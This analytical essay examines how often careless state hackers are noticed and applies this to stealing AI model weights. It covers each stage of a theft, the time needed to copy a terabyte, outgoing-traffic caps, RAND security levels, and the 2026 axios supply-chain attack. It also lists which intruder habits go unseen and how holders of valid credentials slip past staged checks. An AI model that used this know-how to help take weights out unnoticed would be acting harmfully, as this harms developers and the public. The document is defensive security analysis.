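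Security companies also choose which of their findings to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They argue that companies publish reports largely to attract customers, and so prefer to cover new techniques, prominent victims and famous attackers, especially adversaries of the United States. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 22 made them the main subject.

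We can't tell from this how many such attacks the companies left out, because nobody has a complete list to compare with the reports. The independent centres have their own preferences too. The study gives more persuasive evidence that the companies largely ignored commercial spyware, which is sold to governments, even as it spread quickly. Citizen Lab, a university research group, detected servers for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018, but only eight of the 629 company reports followed its use against particular targets.

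These preferences may partly offset the bias in the invented example. A company looking for new techniques might publish one ingenious intrusion and ignore many dull, careless ones. But a spectacular blunder also makes good publicity, particularly if the hackers are North Korean or Iranian. We don't know which effect is larger.

### Malware built to look like Lazarus

Some of the cases publicly attributed to a group may be someone else's work. In February 2018, hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware called Olympic Destroyer, which included a wiper, a program that destroys files. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the wiper had an identical "Rich header" to earlier malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus. A Rich header is stored inside a Windows program and records the tools that built it. SecurityWeek reports that no other files in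 Kaspersky's database had this header. The two programs also deleted files in a similar way, though Kaspersky considered that weak evidence of a connection.

Kaspersky's researchers at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But when they investigated an affected site in South Korea, the attackers' motives and methods didn't fit the group. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the researchers then checked the header by hand and found that it didn't match the program's code, because someone had forged it to look like Lazarus's.

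Establishing who had done it took longer. ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018) reports that by 26 February, US intelligence sources were blaming Russian military spies. Kaspersky still considered the question open, but noticed that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that Fancy Bear had also used. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. SecurityWeek identifies the GRU unit as 74455. Fancy Bear is Unit 26165, according to VPN Central's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials, 2FA secrets* (2026), so Kaspersky's clues pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit.

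The forgers could imitate Lazarus because they had examples of its malware to copy. A group known for reusing its tools is also convenient to blame, since investigators expect to see those tools again. We know about this false flag because it failed. If it had worked, Olympic Destroyer would now count as another case of Lazarus leaving an obvious clue. Researchers can also blame the wrong country without any forgery, as may have happened with KIM. And a disguise can remove a case from a group's record, as MuddyWater's imitation of the Chaos ransomware gang would have done if investigators had believed it.

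### Careless with servers, noticed by victims

Whether operators protect their own servers and whether a victim notices them are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Victim noticed | Victim apparently didn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Careless with own servers | BitMEX, 2025. The operators left their malware's database readable, and an employee recognised the trick. | Oman's Ministry of Justice, 2026. The operator left stolen records in an open directory. |
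| Careful with own servers | Winter Olympics, 2018. The attackers hid well but destroyed files. | No confirmed case. The closest is Stuxnet, which came to light in July 2010 but dated back to at least November 2005. |

Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes how the Olympic attackers had good operational security and made almost no mistakes. Their victims noticed them anyway because the attack was destructive. The open database played no part in how BitMEX noticed its attackers. In both cases, the victim noticed for reasons unrelated to how well the attackers protected their servers.

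Stuxnet was malware that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It put extra stress on their parts over months or years until they broke down. It fits the table imperfectly, because the evidence that its makers were careful comes more from the malware than from their servers. A perfect fit for that cell would be an operation that nobody has discovered, so any case we can list there will fit imperfectly.

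One case per cell can show that a combination is possible, but not how common it is.

### Whether the two kinds of carelessness go together

Victims can probably notice careless operators more easily. Rid and Buchanan describe a trade-off between speed and stealth, because covering your tracks takes time. An operator who won't spend a few minutes closing a public folder may not spend hours learning what normal activity looks like on a victim's network. Hackers also save time by reusing malware and servers. Once researchers publish the details, other organisations can search for the malware and block the servers' addresses.

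Evidence from known operations sometimes helps defenders find others. The antivirus update that exposed the intruders in South Korea's courts may have drawn on malware that researchers had found elsewhere. Anthropic banned two Contagious Interview accounts immediately because the operators had reused addresses that others had reported.

Operators who are careful about one thing can be careless about another. According to Rid and Buchanan, hackers commonly take easy precautions that help the operation succeed, such as encrypting stolen files so that automatic defences don't recognise them on the way out. They less often take harder precautions that mainly obstruct a later investigation, such as changing the times recorded in logs. Victims would struggle to notice hackers with these priorities, but researchers could identify them fairly easily. The Iranian operators in IBM's 2020 videos behaved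 much like this, deleting victims' login warnings while their group left the videos on an open server.

The division of work may matter too. If one person rents the servers and another breaks into networks, the first person's bad habits are weak evidence about the second's.

The connection is probably strongest for lapses that are visible on the victim's network, such as reused malware or a known server address. It's much weaker for an open folder or a traceable email account, which the victim can't normally see. Even a known address helps only if potential victims block it.

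### Stronger services blunder too

A server linked to Fancy Bear suggests that they often don't. Hunt.io captured an open directory on it in January 2026 and described the contents in *Operation Roundish* (2026). Ctrl-Alt-Intel found a second open directory and published *FancyBear Exposed* (2026) in March. Satter (2026), who reviewed the data for Reuters, reports that the hackers broke into at least 284 email inboxes between September 2024 and March 2026. More than 170 belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators, including some at an office that looks for spies in the armed forces.

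Heal Security (2026), a site that reposts security news, says Ukraine's cyber-emergency team publicly linked this server to Fancy Bear in September 2024, and that the group kept using it for more than 500 days. If that's right, the server's address was public for almost the whole period of the break-ins. Hunt.io's analysis supports part of this account. It found that the server's domain already appeared in public threat data about Russian attacks on Ukraine.

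The method helps explain why blocking the server might not have been enough. The malicious code ran when someone opened an email in Roundcube, a webmail program. Among other things, it created a rule that forwarded all the victim's new mail to an account at ProtonMail, an ordinary email provider. The rule was stored on the victim's mail server, so it would keep forwarding mail until someone found and deleted it, even if the victim changed the password or the attack server went offline.

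Some of these intrusions were noticed. Ukraine's computer emergency response team told Reuters that it knew about the hack and had already investigated some of the compromised accounts. It didn't say how it had found them.

The link to Fancy Bear is also uncertain. Hunt.io has medium-high confidence in it and counts 14 similarities with an earlier campaign that ESET had described, but four of the 14 rows in its comparison list new features, which leaves ten. Satter asked two outside researchers, who both agreed that the hackers were tied to Moscow. But ESET's Matthieu Faou couldn't verify that they were Fancy Bear, and TrendAI's Feike Hacquebord disputed that they were.

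Earlier blunders by Russian military intelligence (the GRU) are better documented. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian hacker groups targeted email accounts around the world* describes how Fancy Bear forgot to set its account at Bitly, a link-shortening service, to private. This let the security firm Secureworks watch for months as the group chose its targets. Secureworks published its first report one day after another firm had revealed Fancy Bear's breach of the US Democratic National Committee, according to Maschmeyer and colleagues. In 2018, investigators publicly identified about 305 suspected GRU officers. *How a Blunder Unmasked 305 Russian GRU Agents* (Dettmer, 2018) reports that analysts traced this exposure to the officers' wish to avoid traffic fines.

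Even Stuxnet's makers apparently made a mistake, since researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Duqu, a later spying program. Rid and Buchanan report that when Duqu became public, its operators deleted files from their servers but forgot to overwrite them, so investigators could recover the data. Researchers found this mistake because they were already investigating Duqu. Other careful groups may have left similar files on servers that nobody has had reason to examine.

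The best-known Chinese case is harder to classify because it may not have been a lapse. In February 2024, someone posted on GitHub internal files from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. The files included staff chats and samples of stolen data. If an employee leaked them, it was a betrayal rather than a mistake. Either way, the leak came after i-Soon had obtained the data.

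We can't compare countries by counting their hackers' public mistakes, because researchers look harder for some hackers than for others. A public mistake also doesn't by itself show that an attacker is weak. North Korean and Iranian hackers may still make more mistakes than Russian or Chinese ones.

### What would measure the difference

Exposed servers could provide some of the missing evidence, because they may list victims who never noticed the intrusion. Researchers could ask every organisation on such a list whether it already knew, and if so, when it found out. The answers would give a detection rate for careless operators that counts the intrusions their victims missed. Researchers would learn little about careful operators, who are less likely to leave such a list behind.

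Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Researchers could try something similar with hacking operations. Suppose two teams search separately in the invented example, and each finds half of the 60 careless operations and 5% of the 40 careful ones. Each team finds 32, and about 15 appear on both lists, so the second team has found 47% of the first team's operations. If the second team's 32 were also 47% of all operations, the total would be about 68. The true total is 100, and the estimate is too low because both teams miss nearly all the careful operations.

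Inspections that don't wait for an alert could find more undetected intrusions. South Korean authorities did something like this when they inspected the defence industry in early 2024 and found companies that didn't know hackers had broken in. To estimate how common such intrusions are, inspectors would need to choose companies at random and search each one equally thoroughly. The companies would also need to keep their logs for years, and the inspectors might still miss a thief who had left no trace.

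An experiment could test how particular lapses affect detection. Companies already pay security testers to break into their networks. Researchers could randomly assign some testers to use known malware and previously reported addresses, and others to use new tools and clean servers. A third group would also use new tools and clean servers, but would leave dummy stolen files in an open directory. The researchers would record how often and how quickly companies noticed the break-ins, and whether they found them on their own or after an outside warning. The results would mean little unless the companies' managers kept the tests secret from their security staff.

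## Stealing model weights without being noticed

Until somebody runs such a test at an AI company, the best alternative is to go through a theft of weights stage by stage and ask which of the operators' habits the developer would see.

| Stage | Habit that would probably show | Habit that would hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Unconvincing fake recruiters; malware or addresses that others have already reported | Renting servers with a traceable email address |
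| Reaching the weights | Mass password guessing; new administrator accounts; several password-stealing tools on one machine | A shared password on the operators' own payroll site |
| Copying them | Few habits matter here, because a request for the whole file is unusual whoever makes it | Personas that share a photograph |
| Moving them out | A bulk upload to a public file-sharing service | An open folder on the receiving server, unless a stranger reads it in time |
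| Staying unnoticed | Old tools left running; mail rules with misspelled names | A dropped VPN connection to a relay server |
| Using them | Boasting about the file, selling it or posting it | Almost everything else, because the model no longer runs on the developer's computers |

A developer's defences determine whether it notices the habits in the middle column. Anthropic described some of its own in a 2025 report. Company computers could run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware, and the company set up honeypots for intruders. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person.

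This last rule should work well against groups that rely on stolen passwords. An intruder with one employee's password would still lack the key and would have to send a colleague a request that might look odd. The Iranian operators in IBM's 2020 videos gave up on accounts that required a second proof of identity. But none of this would reveal a fake coding test run on an employee's home laptop.

Anthropic also said these defences were designed to stop state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted methods, not when they single the company out. The defences would arguably cover Contagious Interview's mass approaches to programmers, but not a North Korean mission to steal Anthropic's weights.

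A developer can make the copying of model weights stand out by giving staff little reason to handle the file. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report recommends that employees work with a model through software that lets them use it but makes it hard to copy.

A thief who leaves as soon as the file is out may never commit the lapses that come with a long stay.

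### Three hours in March 2026

A North Korean group has already run malware in a leading AI developer's software process, apparently without targeting that company. On 31 March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of axios, a free package that programs use to exchange data over the web. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week.

The attackers had taken over the computer of the package's lead maintainer. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) excerpted on a security mailing list, the deception involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

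The attackers added a second package, plain-crypto-js, which axios installed automatically. According to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), the package checked the computer's operating system, installed a suitable backdoor, and tried to delete itself and restore the file that had launched it. The backdoor contacted its server every 60 seconds.

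Larsen and colleagues at Google attributed the attack the same day to UNC1069, a North Korean group that mainly steals money. The backdoor was a new version of one the group had used before and had the same uncommon browser label. Someone had also connected to the backdoor's server through an Astrill VPN address that the group had used earlier.

Security companies noticed the attack quickly. According to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, Socket's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js within six minutes, about a quarter of an hour before the first poisoned axios came out. VentureBeat (2026) reports that another firm, Huntress, saw the first infections 89 seconds after the release and confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers.

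Stopping the attack took longer. StepSecurity reported the packages to npm, the service that distributes them. StepSecurity's co-founder also posted warnings on the axios project's page, but the attackers deleted them. Datadog Security Labs explains that a second maintainer couldn't lock the attackers out because the stolen account had more permissions. Trend Micro says npm removed the poisoned versions at about 03:30 UTC, roughly three hours after the first appeared.

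The reused VPN address and browser label helped Google identify the group. But Socket's scanner examines new packages, so it would have flagged this one even if the operators had kept their servers hidden.

One of the poisoned versions ran in an automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications so that customers' computers recognise them as genuine. The process had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of when each reached the machine, but the company replaced the certificate anyway. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The response doesn't mention model weights separately or give the time when OpenAI first noticed the problem.

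OpenAI blamed a mistake in its own settings, which didn't require a fixed version of the code the process fetched or a waiting period for newly released packages. Because npm removed the poisoned versions within about three hours, a one-day waiting period would have kept them out. When attackers later used another package, TanStack, OpenAI (2026) said it had sped up the introduction of waiting periods after the axios attack, but it had to replace signing certificates again.

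The axios case is good evidence that North Korean hackers can complete the first stage at a leading AI developer. It provides little evidence about the later stages, because a machine that signs Mac applications has no obvious need for access to weights.

Investigators have not reported that any of the North Korean or Iranian operations described here took a leading AI developer's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public record leaves out undetected operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

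### How long a terabyte takes

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they take up so much space. A file of a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, is about 1 TB. The shortest time in which a thief could copy the file out is its size divided by the speed of the outgoing connection.

| Outgoing speed | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
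| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 2.5 years |

A model stored at 16 bits per weight would take twice as long, and one stored at 4 bits half as long.

In three hours, the time the axios attackers had, a thief could copy 135 GB at 100 Mbit/s, which is less than a seventh of the file. At 1,000 Mbit/s, the thief could copy the whole file in less than three hours. But a developer can't count on noticing a theft that quickly. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, and copying the file at 1 Mbit/s would take only 93. A developer that took 122 days to notice would need to limit transfers to well below 1 Mbit/s.

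### Limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A low limit makes a theft take longer, and a thief who tries to go faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also said that to introduce the limits it had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped with detection in general. Its limits may well be tighter now.

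RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits in 2024. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people are using a model at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second. The answers add up to 1,600 Mbit/s, enough to carry the whole 1 TB file in under an hour and a half. If all that traffic passes through one gateway, no limit that permits the answers will prevent the theft. A system that serves only the company's own researchers might need a thousandth of that capacity or less, so the company could set a much lower limit.

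*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for training and internal use, developers keep model weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no connection to the outside world, where only tested and signed code can run. Hardware would cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, and anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from several AI developers, but those companies haven't necessarily adopted it.

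According to *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, the draft's section on outgoing data, the cap should prevent a theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Anthropic's 2025 approach slows the thief down so that the developer has more time to notice the theft, which helps most against thieves who make visible mistakes. A low enough hardware cap would also stop a careful thief.

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. The draft therefore suggests processing the output inside the enclave first, for example by removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the cap would make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The cap also wouldn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and RAND warns that a thief can get the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of a company's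 security is excellent.

### Terabyte thefts from ordinary networks

North Korean hackers have moved this much data before. They took 1,014 GB from South Korea's courts at an average of under 0.2 Mbit/s, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s would not necessarily have stopped them. The North Korean group Andariel took 1.2 TB from South Korean companies.

These thefts don't show that a model would be equally easy to steal. The courts were poorly defended, and their files are useful individually, so a thief who has to stop halfway still has half of them. An incomplete copy of a model's weights generally won't run as a working model, so a developer who interrupts the copying at 60% has probably prevented most of the harm, though the thief may still learn something about the model's design.

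Other differences favour the thief. AI developers routinely move huge datasets and saved versions of models between machines, so a terabyte may attract less attention than it would at a courthouse. They also tend to have much faster connections, which could cut the copying time from months to hours if no limit applies.

### How the chances of notice combine

To go unnoticed, a thief has to get through every stage of the theft without alerting the developer. Suppose each of the first five stages independently has a 30% chance of alerting the developer. The thief then has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting through all five unnoticed, so the developer notices about 83% of thefts. With a 10% chance at each stage, the developer notices about 41%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the example shows why several mediocre defences can be fairly good together.

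Some of these alerts would come too late, because by the fifth stage the thief has already taken the file and is only trying to stay unnoticed. Counting only the first four stages gives 76% and 34%.

The stages are also unlikely to be independent. A thief who logs in with the valid credentials of an engineer permitted to work with the weights may look normal at every stage. If the first check misses this person, the others probably will too. Suppose half of all thieves have such credentials and a 5% chance of being noticed at each stage, while the other half have a 55% chance. The average chance per stage is still 30%, but over all the stages the developer notices 23% of the first group and 98% of the second. That is 60% of all thieves, compared with 83% when the stages were independent.

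The stages can also share weaknesses on the developer's side. The same few people may handle every alert, and they may be asleep or busy. South Korea's Onnara platform recorded failed logins for years and nobody responded, so more records of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Requiring a second person's approval helps partly because that person can become suspicious even when the login is valid.

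A state can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 17% chance of going unnoticed, four independent attempts give the thieves a 52% chance of at least one undetected success. In practice, later attempts would probably be harder, because a developer that has caught one thief has good reason to improve its defences.

### RAND's categories of attacker

RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks by the resources behind them, in five "operational capacity" categories.

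| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

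The numbers are rough equivalents, and insiders in OC3 have far less money but much better access. The categories describe operations, so one country's operations can fall into several. RAND puts many of the leading state-sponsored groups in OC4, but a state's cheap campaign of fake job interviews might look more like OC2 or OC3.

RAND cites an allegation, based on a defector's 2015 claim, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. If that's anywhere near right, the most expensive OC5 operation would use up more than a year's spending, but North Korea could afford many OC4 operations. The categories don't measure how careful the operators are, so a well-funded team could still leave a folder exposed.

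RAND matched each category with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and warn that the buildings and hardware take years to prepare.

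RAND has since extended the framework beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same five categories to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Someone can pass these on in a conversation or a short message, so limiting outgoing traffic does almost nothing to protect them. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources. A North Korean who got a research job under a false name might learn valuable techniques in ordinary meetings without copying any files.

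The budgets in the 2024 table may already be out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on the 2024 study, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. If he's right, one person with $10,000 and several weeks can now do more than RAND's experts assumed.

### After the copy is complete

A developer that discovers the theft afterwards can't disable the copy, but it can still replace stolen passwords and keys and check whether the thief took anything else. If the thief still has access, cutting it off may protect the next model.

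The developer can also try to make the stolen model harder to use. NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with openly available weights, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. The developer could ask the companies that operate these data centres to look for the model and take it down. This would work poorly against a state with its own computers. A 1 TB model would need at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold it, and a government could probably obtain that many even under sanctions.

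A late response also protects less. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a developer that learns of a theft after a year may find that anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills. A warning would have done the most good in the first few months, while the thief had those skills to itself.

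The thief may also lose control of the file. North Korean and Iranian operators have left stolen records in open folders, and Stykas found victims' data on the Contagious Interview servers he entered. These operators could expose a stolen model in the same way. An open folder might reveal the theft to the developer, but criminals and other governments also scan the internet and could download the file first.

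Leaked weights can spread widely. RAND says that Meta's language model, one of the most capable of its time, leaked irreversibly in 2023, and that the same arguably happened with a Mistral model that became public in January 2024. Once a model is public, according to RAND, securing particular copies no longer has any value. The developer would then have to assume that people who could never have broken into its network can run the model without its safeguards.
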